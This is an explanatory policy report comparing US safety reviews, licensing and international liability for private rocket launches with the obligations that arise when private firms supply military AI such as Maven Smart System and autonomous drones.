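# State safety obligations when private firms build military AI, compared with private rocket launches

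## How private firms took over rocket launching and entered military AI

In the United States, private companies now launch most rockets and write much of the software the armed forces use to find and choose targets. Either activity can kill bystanders, such as when a rocket falls on a town or a strike hits the wrong house. A government that relies on private firms for this work still has to decide what to check beforehand and who will compensate the injured. Congress settled most of this for rockets in two laws, passed in 1984 and 1988. It has passed no equivalent for military AI, which companies supply mostly under purchase contracts.

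The launch laws rely on three mechanisms. In a safety review, a government agency checks before a launch that the danger to the public is acceptably small. Third-party liability is the duty to pay for death, injury or property damage suffered by third parties, meaning people and property owners who take no part in an activity but may be harmed by it. Indemnification is a promise by the state to pay claims that a company would otherwise have to pay.

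### From government rockets to licensed launches

Through the 1960s and 1970s, only NASA and the Department of Defense launched rockets from American soil, and the Air Force ran the main military ranges. A company that owned a satellite had to pay the government to launch it. According to The Space Review's *Congress and commerce in the final frontier (part 1)*, the government intended to launch every American satellite on the Space Shuttle, the reusable crewed spacecraft that NASA introduced in the early 1980s. The Shuttle soon proved unable to fly often enough to meet demand.

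In 1982, a company called Space Services carried out the first private launch, sending its Conestoga rocket on a short test flight from Matagorda Island, off the Texas coast. The rocket did not reach orbit. To get permission, the company had to work through 18 government agencies and 22 federal statutes, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches today. International treaty law made the United States responsible for authorising the flight, but no agency had the job of doing so.

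In 1983, President Reagan ordered the government to help companies enter the rocket launch business. Firms had been asking to carry on with expendable rockets, the single-use vehicles that the Shuttle was to replace. Reagan's directive, printed by the Marshall Institute as *NSDD 94 Commercialization of Expendable Launch Vehicles*, cites a four-month interagency study that had concluded that a private rocket industry would help the economy and make the country's launch capability more robust.

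Proposals differed on which agency should be in charge. One bill in Congress named the Department of Commerce and another the FAA, while other people suggested the State Department or NASA, according to the FAA's *Commercial Space Industry*. The Department of Transportation won the role by pointing to its experience as a deregulator. Reagan made the appointment by executive order in February 1984, and the Commercial Space Launch Act made it law that October. Companies also wanted the statute, because a later president could have undone an executive order. The launch licence therefore began partly as a favour to industry, since it let companies deal with one office instead of 18. The Act also required licensed companies to carry liability insurance, and it told the department both to promote commercial launching and to protect the public from it. The FAA took over both tasks in 1995.

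For some years there were few private launches for the law to govern, because the Shuttle still carried most commercial satellites and private rockets could not easily compete with it. In January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. That August, Reagan announced that the Shuttle would no longer launch commercial satellites, in part to give private rockets a market.

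The companies now had customers but were worried about insurance. At House hearings in September 1987 they testified that the insurance requirements were a serious barrier to entry, and nobody was sure that insurers would cover the risk. European governments had promised to cover their main rival, the European company Arianespace, against unlimited liability. Congress responded with the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act, which became law in November 1988 after the House approved the final text by 355 votes to 1. Under the act, a launch company insures itself up to a set amount, and the government may pay successful third-party claims above that amount, up to a ceiling.

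The first licensed launches followed in 1989. There were four that year, 22 in 1998 and only one in 2011, according to the FAA's *Commercial Space Data*. It took 32 years to reach 500 licensed operations and four more to reach 1,000, according to the FAA's *1000 Commercial Space Operations Fact Sheet*. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) lists about 676 launches and reentries from 1989 to the end of fiscal 2023 (the federal fiscal year ends in September). Fiscal 2025 alone had a record 204, according to the FAA's 2026 forecast. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,170, including flights under experimental permits as well as full licences. None of those flights injured or killed a member of the public.

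The FAA had forecast 209 to 214 operations for fiscal 2026, but licensed launches fell that year, according to SatNews' *FAA Licensed Launches Decline in FY2026* (2026). The lawyers Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2026) report that the government still expects to support more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030 under the national space transportation policy of August 2026. The FAA's high forecast for 2030 is 385.

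SpaceX dominates the private launch industry. It carried out 161 of the 195 licensed launches in fiscal 2025, and five other operators carried out the rest. The industry also still depends on the state for launch sites. Of those 195 launches, 163 left from three federal sites, Cape Canaveral, Vandenberg and the Kennedy Space Center.

### From weapons contractors to AI suppliers

Private firms have supplied the American military since the country's founding, so military AI has no equivalent of 1984, when the state stepped back and let companies into rocket launching. But the government has come to keep less of the work for itself. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes how government planners in the Second World War dictated what industry made, allocated scarce materials, and set prices and wages. From the end of the 1970s, and faster in the two decades after,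 the government outsourced the development of military technology and gave up much of its own capacity to build weapons, maintain them and manage their purchase. It hoped competition would make innovation cheaper and faster. After the Cold War, defence budgets fell, the industry merged into a handful of dominant firms, and costs did not come down. Toh and Mullins tell this history to support their case that the government should rebuild its own expertise, but the shift towards private firms is clear enough.

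Private firms entered military AI through Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven was meant to have software review the footage first. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested against its involvement. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place and has been the main industry partner ever since. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

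The next suppliers were the developers of large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Anthropic was the first of them to put its models on classified military networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks instead of answering single questions.

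The announcement gave few details. More came out in September 2026, after the news site The Intercept sued for the documents and obtained over 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. All four agreements also provide for the company and the military to share information with each other, which makes them much closer to joint development than to an ordinary software sale.

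In May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the group of companies that may deploy AI on its classified networks. The War Department (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) lists eight companies in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models, is not among them. The eight may deploy their products "for lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). The department calls all eight "frontier" AI companies, though they sell different things. OpenAI and Google develop leading models, NVIDIA is best known for the chips that models run on, and Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly rent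 out computing power.

Much of the military's use of AI is for office work. More than 1.3 million of the department's personnel used GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, in its first five months. The harder questions about safety and liability concern AI used in the steps leading to a strike.

### A targeting platform and a drone that picks its own targets

Maven Smart System is the main product of Project Maven and the clearest existing case of a decision-support system, meaning software that gives people analysis or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. It puts intelligence from many sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A user can select the box, see which aircraft or weapons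 are nearby, and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The software also ranks the options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. The system also includes language models, so analysts can ask questions in plain English or request possible courses of action.

The system has made targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using it needed about 20 people to match the performance of the best-known American targeting cell of the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before it. CSIS also holds that the speed need not reduce rigour or judgement, but it offers no error rates to support this, so the claim is much weaker than the one about speed.

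Public money paid for the system's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. It had over 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that the number has since grown to about 80,000. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that it become a program of record, a formal acquisition program in the Pentagon's budget, which suggests that the Pentagon plans to keep it long term.

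With Maven, a person still orders the strike, but an autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In a hypothetical example, a company sells an army a small armed drone. A soldier marks an area on a map, sets the drone to look for armoured vehicles, and launches it. The drone's software then compares its camera images with patterns it has learned, selects a match and steers the drone into it without anyone approving that particular target.

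Suppose the match is a farmer's tractor. The farmer is a third party, much like someone living under a rocket's flight path. The same could happen with Maven if the software put a box around the tractor and a tired officer accepted it, but at least one person could have looked again. With the drone, the only person between the company's software and the death was the soldier who launched it, who never saw the tractor.

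### A licence to operate and a contract to supply

The main structural difference between the two industries is that a launch company needs a licence to operate and may then fly for many customers, while a military AI company sells to the authority that will use its product. SpaceX does both. It must satisfy the FAA, which is not buying the flight, to launch its rockets, but its agreement for AI on classified networks is with the Department of Defense, which buys the product, uses it and judges whether it is good enough.

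The word "licence" has two meanings here. An FAA licence is the state's permission for a company to launch rockets, while Palantir sells the state a licence to use its Maven Smart System.

Governments accounted for 53% of the launch industry's worldwide revenue in 2024, and launches of US government satellites alone accounted for 22%, according to the Congressional Research Service. Having a government customer does not by itself exempt a launch from licensing. SpaceX's flights to the International Space Station for NASA, for example, come under the FAA's rules. The exemption covers launches that the government carries out for itself, where the agency in charge is responsible for safety and the FAA has no say. Military AI looks more like the exempt category, since soldiers operate the finished product and no regulator like the FAA oversees what the supplier provides to them.

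Military AI also differs from a government-run launch, because an agency that launches its own rocket can be expected to understand it. Toh and Mullins argue that the military largely rents its AI and so has limited capacity to oversee the models and data behind life-and-death decisions.

A proposed Senate bill would narrow that gap without creating a licence. Vincent (2026) described it in October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. They would have to report worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding it to be material. The reports would go to the Pentagon, which also buys and uses the models.

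## What states owe for the acts of private firms in space and in war

Launch licences have a basis in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which every major space power has joined. The treaty requires states to authorise and supervise private space activities and makes them answerable to other states for those activities. No treaty sets the same rule for companies that make weapons or military software, including those with military AI contracts. A state's obligations for these companies depend on the laws of war and on the rules of state responsibility, which determine when a breach of international law counts as the act of a state and what the state then owes.

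### The Outer Space Treaty's rule on private companies

Before the treaty's terms were settled, the Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States did not. They compromised by allowing companies to operate there as long as a state was always responsible for them, which *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) calls "private activity but public responsibility". The UN General Assembly adopted this compromise in a 1963 resolution, and Article VI of the treaty repeats the resolution's wording almost exactly.

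Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out, and requires states to ensure that those activities comply with the treaty. If an American company tested a weapon on the Moon, which the treaty forbids, the United States would be in breach just as if NASA had done it. The article also provides that private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Each state chooses its own method, and the United States uses the FAA's licensing system for launches. When an international organisation such as the European Space Agency carries out activities in space, both the organisation and those of its members that have joined the treaty are responsible.

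The treaty does not define "national activities". Some scholars take the phrase to cover whatever a state's citizens and companies do in space. Others limit it to activities the state helped to launch, and others extend it to everything within the state's legal jurisdiction. A SpaceX launch from Florida is an American activity under all three readings.

A few writers argue that purely private activities are not "national" activities, so a state need only authorise and supervise them. Jack Wright Nelson, in Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), considers this reading arguable but doubts that it would change much. A state cannot lawfully authorise what the treaty forbids it to do itself, and if it missed a violation, other states could accuse it of failing to supervise. State practice also supports the traditional reading.

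### Liability for damage, with or without fault

Article VI concerns breaches of the rules, while under Article VII a state can owe money for damage even if it broke no rule. A state is liable if it launches an object, pays another to launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention, sets out the details.

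A launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The claimant has to show that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the object damages another state's spacecraft in space, the launching state pays only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. The stricter rule roughly covers people who, unlike satellite operators, did not choose to take the risk.

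The main defence against absolute liability is that the claimant's side caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. The convention sets no ceiling on compensation. If several states took part in a launch, the victim's state can demand the whole sum from any one of them.

Only states (and some international organisations) can use this procedure. The victim's government presents the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year, and the victim does not have to sue in the launching state's courts first. If talks fail, either side can call for a three-member commission, but its award is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be. The convention does not cover harm to the launching state's own nationals. If an American rocket hit a farm in Mexico, Mexico could claim compensation from the United States, but an American farmer in Texas would have to rely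 on American law.

The best-known claim involved Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor. It broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive material across 124,000 square kilometres, according to the Canadian government's *COSMOS 954*. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. The search and clean-up lasted until October and recovered about 0.1% of the satellite's power source.

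The documents in the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) put the cost of the operation at almost C$14 million, of which Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. Canada relied on the Liability Convention, on Article VII, and on general principles of law, including the violation of its sovereignty. Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had made a mistake. In April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement".

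That was about half of the claim and a fifth of the total cost. The settlement contains no admission of liability and does not mention the convention, so it is weak evidence of what a commission would have awarded. Cosmos 954 belonged to a state, but the launching state would be liable in the same way for a private satellite.

### Whether Article VI binds companies directly

A treaty can bind the United States without binding American companies. Some treaties are "self-executing", meaning they become domestic law at once. Others create a duty towards foreign states, but US courts and agencies cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law. *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* (Montgomery, 2018) argues that Article VI is the second kind, so the FAA cannot use it to keep a company out of space.

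Montgomery relies mainly on *Medellín v. Texas*, a 2008 case about the promise in the UN Charter to comply with judgments of the International Court of Justice. The Supreme Court held that this promise was not self-executing and that the president could not enforce it by memorandum. Montgomery reads Article VI the same way. She argues that the words "shall require" refer to future action, and that it is up to Congress to decide which activities need permission, what form it takes and how often to inspect. She adds that the chief American negotiator, Arthur Goldberg, told the Senate that only the provisions he had identified were self-executing, and Article VI was not among them.

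The FAA has acted on a different view. It reviews payloads before launch and has statutory power to block any that would jeopardise American foreign policy interests. In 1999 it declined to clear a nuclear-powered space tug because no agency would supervise it in orbit. In 2016 it cleared Moon Express's lunar lander, relying on commitments it could enforce, but warned that later missions might require new legal authority. A White House report that year found that existing rules gave no clear way to meet Article VI for new kinds of activity. Paul Dembling, NASA's general counsel during the negotiations, had written in 1967 that Article VI would prohibit "strictly private, unregulated activity" in space.

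Montgomery correctly replies that Dembling did not address self-execution. Her case against the FAA is weaker, because the agency relies on its statutory power over payloads as well as on the treaty. She answers that a power to protect foreign policy interests is not a power to make law, and *Medellín* does not clearly settle that point. All sides agree that launches themselves need a licence under the 1984 Act. Even a military AI treaty modelled on Article VI would probably need an act of Congress before an agency could enforce it against a company.

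### The general rule for private conduct

Outside space law, a state is not normally responsible for what a private company does. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). Lawyers widely regard the articles as a statement of customary law, which binds all states, though they are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act if it is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's international obligations.

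Four of the articles matter most for contractors:

- Article 4 covers state organs, such as soldiers, ministers and the officials who buy weapons.
- Article 5 covers a person or company that the law empowers to exercise government authority, such as a firm running a prison, while it is exercising that authority.
- Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
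- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Selling a drone to an army does not meet any of these tests. Article 8 comes closest, because the military may fund a system and write its specifications. But the International Court of Justice requires "effective control", meaning that the state directed or enforced the unlawful conduct itself. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, prefers the looser "overall control" test from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, arguing that direct orders are hard to prove when AI is involved. However, the tribunal used that test for armed groups, which are not much like software suppliers.

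A state can still be responsible for its own failure to prevent private harm. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. Human rights law also requires states to take reasonable steps to protect people within their jurisdiction from one another. Lawyers call these duties of due diligence, meaning that the state must make a reasonable effort. A state that regulated a company sensibly therefore owes nothing if an accident happens anyway.

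Under space law, a state cannot escape responsibility on the ground that a private firm acted. Von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* (2025), describes states as "uniquely, directly, and comprehensively responsible" for private activities in space. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds no general regime that makes a state liable for its objects, only special regimes for such things as spacecraft and hazardous activities that cause cross-border harm. A falling satellite is therefore enough by itself to make a state liable, but a stray drone is not.

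### The duties that apply to military AI

The 1949 Geneva Conventions share a first article, Common Article 1, in which states undertake to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them. The United States is a party, so the duty binds it. At a minimum, a state must train its forces and take steps to prevent violations. Many lawyers think it must also try to make other states comply. The US government has rejected that wider reading, for example in a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser.

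Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty obligation. The Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons under its own rules since 1974. These rules may have much the same effect in practice, but the Pentagon can change them without other states' consent.

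Under Article 3 of the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, a state that violates the convention's rules must pay compensation "if the case demands". The state is also responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I imposes the same duty on states that have joined it.

Both compensation rules require a violation. The laws of war forbid attacks aimed at civilians and require feasible precautions to spare them, and these rules bind the United States as customary law. But they allow some unintended civilian deaths if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The family of someone who dies in a lawful strike therefore has no right to compensation under either compensation rule, though there are proposals to change that.

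### Responsibility before a weapon is used

Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state can break the law when it develops or buys a military AI system, well before a strike goes wrong.

She starts from the premise that a state can breach international law without causing damage. The company's work may not be attributable to the state, but the decision to buy it is, because the officials who make that decision are state organs under Article 4. Common Article 1, Article 36 and human rights law already apply when they decide. So if they buy a targeting system without properly checking whether it can comply with the laws of war, the state has committed a breach before anyone uses the system.

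Boutin concludes that the state must therefore test what it buys and ask the supplier for the information it needs, and that neither secrecy nor technical complexity is an excuse for failing to do so. If a system cannot be made to comply, in her view, the state must stop developing it or give humans a larger part in its use. She also argues that Article 36 covers some software that is not itself a weapon, because it can be a "means or method of warfare". On that view, a state bound by the protocol would have to review a targeting platform like Maven as well as the missiles it helps to direct.

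Boutin's argument is strongest for states that have joined Additional Protocol I, since Article 36 expressly covers the development and acquisition of weapons. For the United States, which has not joined, it has to rest mainly on Common Article 1, which has no rule on testing software. Enforcement would also be hard, because there is no victim before a weapon is used, and another state would need access to secret test results and a court with jurisdiction. Even so, the argument gives a state that buys software it does not understand a legal reason to find out how it works. It does not make the state liable for every failure, and Boutin accepts that strict liability (liability despite proper care) would need new rules.

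### Four cases

**A test accident at home.** A company is testing an armed drone in southern Arizona when the drone crashes into a house and kills the owner. The company's act does not count as an act of the state unless the military was directing the test, and the laws of war do not apply because there is no armed conflict. Without military direction, the United States would be responsible under international law only if it had failed to take reasonable steps to protect life, for example by leaving dangerous tests unregulated. Otherwise, the family's claim falls under American law. The same would be true of a rocket crash, because the Liability Convention does not cover harm to the launching state's own nationals.

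The liability rules differ when the harm occurs in another country. If a private company's failed rocket launch killed someone in Mexico, the United States would be absolutely liable, because the Liability Convention covers attempted launches. If a private company's drone killed someone there, Mexico would have to show that the United States had failed in its own duties.

In the earlier example, a soldier launched a contractor's drone that hit a farmer's tractor. The soldier is a state organ, so the strike is an act of the state, whoever built the drone. Boutin and Pacholska both argue that the drone's autonomy does not break this link. Somebody decided to deploy the drone and chose the area and the targets it would look for, and that decision is attributable to the state.

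The state owes something only if it broke the law. Using the drone was a breach if the commander could not foresee that it would attack only lawful targets. The law usually excuses a purely mechanical failure as an event beyond the state's control. Pacholska notes that a design flaw the state overlooked could instead point to a failure of the weapons review. The distinction may be hard to apply to machine learning, because a drone can mistake a tractor for a tank even when every part works as designed.

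**A wrong target recommended by software.** Suppose Maven marks the tractor as a military vehicle and an officer approves the strike. The officer's decision is again an act of the state. Boutin thinks this decision is a weaker basis for state responsibility if the software works too fast for the officer to judge its advice. In that case she would rely on the decision to adopt the system, for which the state is also responsible.

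It is harder to say whether an honest mistake breaks the law at all. Pacholska imagines a military base whose defence system flags a group of villagers approaching at night. They are fleeing an attack and carrying machetes to protect themselves. Human sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander orders the system to fire. Pacholska argues that the state has not violated the ban on attacking civilians if the commander took every feasible precaution.

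Other lawyers disagree, because the ban as written does not mention intent. Pacholska admits that the support for her view is modest, but it includes a 2005 ruling by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission and the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which commanders are judged by their good faith and the information they had. If she is right, a state may owe nothing for killing civilians on the advice of faulty software, as long as its officers checked the advice properly. It may still pay voluntarily, as the United States did, without admitting legal responsibility, after its 2015 air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Many lawyers considered that strike plainly unlawful.

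If an American company sells targeting software to a foreign army that uses it to attack civilians, the foreign state is responsible for the attack. The sale is not an act of the United States, but a government decision to license the export is. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible if it helps another state commit a wrongful act while knowing the circumstances of that act. The help must be intended to facilitate the act and must actually do so, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it.

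The Arms Trade Treaty goes further for the states that have joined it. They must refuse exports that they know would be used for war crimes and assess the risk of serious violations before approving others. Boutin argues that the treaty covers AI for use in weapons systems. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

Zigane argues that American military aid to Israel meets the conditions of Article 16, because UN reports had put Washington on notice of violations involving AI. The reports are good evidence of knowledge but weaker evidence of intent, since a state can mean to support an ally's military operations without meaning to support its violations. By contrast, if a company launches a foreign customer's satellite from Florida and the rocket falls on a third country, the United States is liable as a launching state, whatever it knew or intended.

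## How governments review the safety of private launches

The United States is liable for the damage that private launches cause in other countries, so it has a strong reason to check rockets beforehand. The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation does the checking. It had 158 staff in August 2024, about two-thirds of them working on licences. Anyone launching from American territory needs a licence from this office, as does an American company launching from abroad.

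The FAA accepts some risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, it aims to keep harm to the public rare and the danger from rockets small compared with everyday dangers, such as the risk that cars pose to pedestrians.

### Getting a licence

A company must consult the FAA before it applies for a launch licence. They discuss what the licence will cover and how the company plans to show that it meets each rule, which can take months or years. By law, the FAA must approve or refuse a formal application within 180 days of accepting it for review. The FAA can pause this period while it waits for missing information, and it must tell two congressional committees if it misses the deadline.

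In the policy review, the FAA asks the Defense Department, the State Department and other agencies whether the launch would harm national security or foreign policy, or conflict with the country's treaty obligations. The payload review covers the same questions for whatever the rocket will carry, and also whether it is safe. The FAA does not review payloads that the government owns or that certain other agencies already regulate.

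The safety review is the largest part of the process. The company has to show how it looks for things that could go wrong and how likely the rocket is to hurt somebody. It must also appoint a safety official, who may examine any part of the operation and reports directly to the mission director. The mission director gives final approval to launch and has to address every concern the official raises. The company's own people therefore do some of the day-to-day supervision.

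The company also has to prove that it could pay for the largest loss the FAA thinks reasonably likely, usually by buying insurance. The FAA studies the launch's effects on the environment, and the company signs an agreement with air traffic control about closing airspace. At a federal site such as Cape Canaveral, the company must also follow the site's safety rules.

One licence can cover many launches of the same family of rockets from several sites, so the FAA does not have to start its review afresh each time SpaceX launches.

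### Expected casualties

The main measure in the safety review is expected casualties, the average number of people outside the operation whom a launch is predicted to kill or seriously hurt. The calculation covers falling debris, toxic gases and distant blast waves. The limits below come from *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

| Who is at risk | What the FAA limits | Limit per launch |
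|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected casualties | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) |
| Any one member of the public | Chance of death or serious injury | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Workers at neighbouring sites, as a group | Expected casualties | 0.0002 (1 in 5,000) |
| Any one of those workers | Chance of death or serious injury | 1 in 100,000 |
| An aircraft | Chance that dangerous debris hits it | 1 in 1,000,000 |

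The figure for the public leaves out people in aircraft, whom the FAA protects mainly by closing airspace.

In simplified form, the formula is:

E = (p₁ × c₁) + (p₂ × c₂) + …

Here E is the expected number of casualties, each p is the chance of a particular failure, and each c is the average number of casualties if that failure happens. For falling debris, c is roughly the total area in which the debris would hurt someone, multiplied by the number of people per square kilometre.

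Suppose a rocket can fail in two ways, and in both its debris would hurt anyone within a total area of 0.001 square kilometres (1,000 square metres). If it exploded just after lift-off, over a coast with one person per square kilometre, the average number of casualties would be 0.001. If it veered inland and came down on a town with 500 people per square kilometre, the average would be 0.5.

Engineers put the chance of the coastal explosion at 1 in 50 and the chance of a crash on the town at 1 in 10,000. The expected casualties are:

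(0.02 × 0.001) + (0.0001 × 0.5) = 0.00002 + 0.00005 = 0.00007

This is below 0.0001, so the launch passes. Each person in the town faces a risk of about 1 in 100 million, which is far below the individual limit.

Most of the total comes from the crash on the town, the failure engineers are least likely to have seen. If the true chance of that crash is 1 in 5,000, the total rises to 0.00012 and the launch should not go ahead. Engineers can easily misjudge the chance by that much for a new rocket with few past flights.

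The limit has changed little in recent years. Until 2016, each of the three hazards had its own limit of 0.00003. An FAA rule that year replaced these with a single limit for all three combined, now 0.0001.

These limits apply to each launch, and the safety criteria set no annual limit on casualties. The government wants 10,000 licensed launches a year by 2035, according to *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs* (Novelly, 2026). If every launch carried the maximum permitted risk, the rules would allow an average of one death or serious injury a year.

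### Who can destroy a failing rocket

A launch can have a low average risk even if one possible failure would be disastrous. The rocket in the example passes, even though a crash on the town would cause 0.5 casualties on average. The rules therefore also set requirements for individual failures. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, the company must be able to end the flight early or satisfy the FAA that the rocket has proved reliable enough. If the figure is above 0.01, a company that relies on ending the flight needs an especially dependable system for doing so.

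Ending a flight usually means blowing up the rocket or shutting off its engines before it can reach people. Suppose the company in the example adds a system that works 999 times in 1,000 and brings a straying rocket down on the empty coast. Total expected casualties would fall from 0.00007 to about 0.00002.

For decades, an Air Force officer at Cape Canaveral or Vandenberg decided whether to destroy a rocket in flight. The officer followed the rocket on tracking displays and, if it crossed a line drawn in advance, sent a radio signal that set off explosives on board. The officer did not work for the launch company and had no stake in the mission's success.

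Many rockets now carry a computer that can destroy them without human approval if they cross position limits that engineers loaded before the flight. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch from Florida in February 2017. An automatic system reacts faster than a person and needs less equipment and fewer staff on the ground, so it makes frequent launches easier.

People still choose the limits before the flight. They have to allow for the delay before the system acts and the chance that it fails, and avoid destroying a rocket when that would endanger more people than letting it fly on. The user of an autonomous weapon also makes the main choices beforehand, but the weapon's software has to distinguish a tank from a tractor, which is harder than checking measurements against fixed limits, as the rocket's computer does.

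### What a licence does not cover

The FAA does not license launches that the government carries out for itself, such as Air Force missile tests and flights of NASA's Moon rocket.

The FAA does not check whether a rocket is likely to complete its mission. A rocket that explodes over a closed stretch of sea may have met every safety requirement of its licence, even if the explosion destroys a customer's satellite.

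Since 2004, Congress has largely barred the FAA from making rules for the safety of passengers and crew on private spacecraft, except in response to a serious accident or a close call. Companies must instead warn passengers of the risks and get their written consent. Congress has extended the ban several times, most recently until January 2028, to give a young industry time to test designs.

A crash in 2014 showed that public safety can be hard to separate from flight safety. SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic's tourist flights, broke up over the Mojave Desert in California. The co-pilot died and the pilot was seriously injured, but nobody on the ground was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents independently of the FAA, found that the co-pilot had unlocked the plane's movable tail too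 early. It blamed Scaled for failing to guard against a single human error.

The NTSB also criticised the FAA. SpaceShipTwo was flying under an experimental permit, which is for test flights and is simpler than a licence. The rules required Scaled to analyse the dangers of human error. Its analysis was inadequate, and FAA reviewers missed this both when they first granted the permit and when they renewed it. The FAA later waived the requirement, but it did not make sure that Scaled was taking the precautions the waiver relied on.

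According to the NTSB, reviewers felt pressure to meet a 120-day deadline and had too little direct contact with Scaled's engineers. They also had no clear distinction between protecting the public and making sure the flight succeeded. The case is strong evidence that a regulator can approve a flawed safety analysis even when the rules require a sound one.

### Inspections, investigations and fines

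The FAA can inspect a company's sites after granting a licence. It can suspend or revoke the licence if the company has not substantially followed the rules, or if this is necessary to protect the public. It can also suspend a licence after a launch that killed or seriously injured someone, if further flights would probably do the same. The law requires such a suspension to be as brief as possible.

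Fines can reach $100,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. In 2024 the FAA proposed to fine SpaceX $633,009 over two launches in 2023. It alleged that the company had used a new control room and a new fuel depot without approval, among other things. The fine is small for SpaceX, and a launch delay could easily cost it more.

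When a launch goes wrong, the company normally leads the investigation. Fortune's *U.S. grounds SpaceX’s Starship rocket after part of it exploded* (2025) explains that the company must identify any corrective actions, which the FAA reviews before deciding whether the rocket can fly again. A company can ask to resume flights before the investigation ends if it shows that it has taken preventive measures and that the accident did not endanger the public.

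The FAA can also agree in advance that certain failures during a test will not require an investigation. It did this for parts of Starship's ninth flight in May 2025, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9*. SpaceX lost both stages of the rocket but had to investigate only the loss of the upper stage.

### The safety record and Starship

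No member of the public has been killed or injured so far, which is encouraging but cannot show that companies are staying within the casualty limit. If all of the roughly 1,170 flights under FAA licences and permits had run exactly at the limit, the expected total would have been about 0.12 casualties. Even at ten times the limit, there would have been roughly a one-in-three chance that nobody got hurt.

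Starship has been the hardest test of this review process. It is the largest rocket ever built, and SpaceX develops it by flying prototypes that often fail. On the first flight, in April 2023, the engines tore up the launch pad and threw concrete across the surrounding area. The rocket then lost control and its automatic system set off the explosives, but it took about 40 seconds to break up. The FAA listed 63 corrective actions and did not allow another flight until November, when both stages of the rocket exploded.

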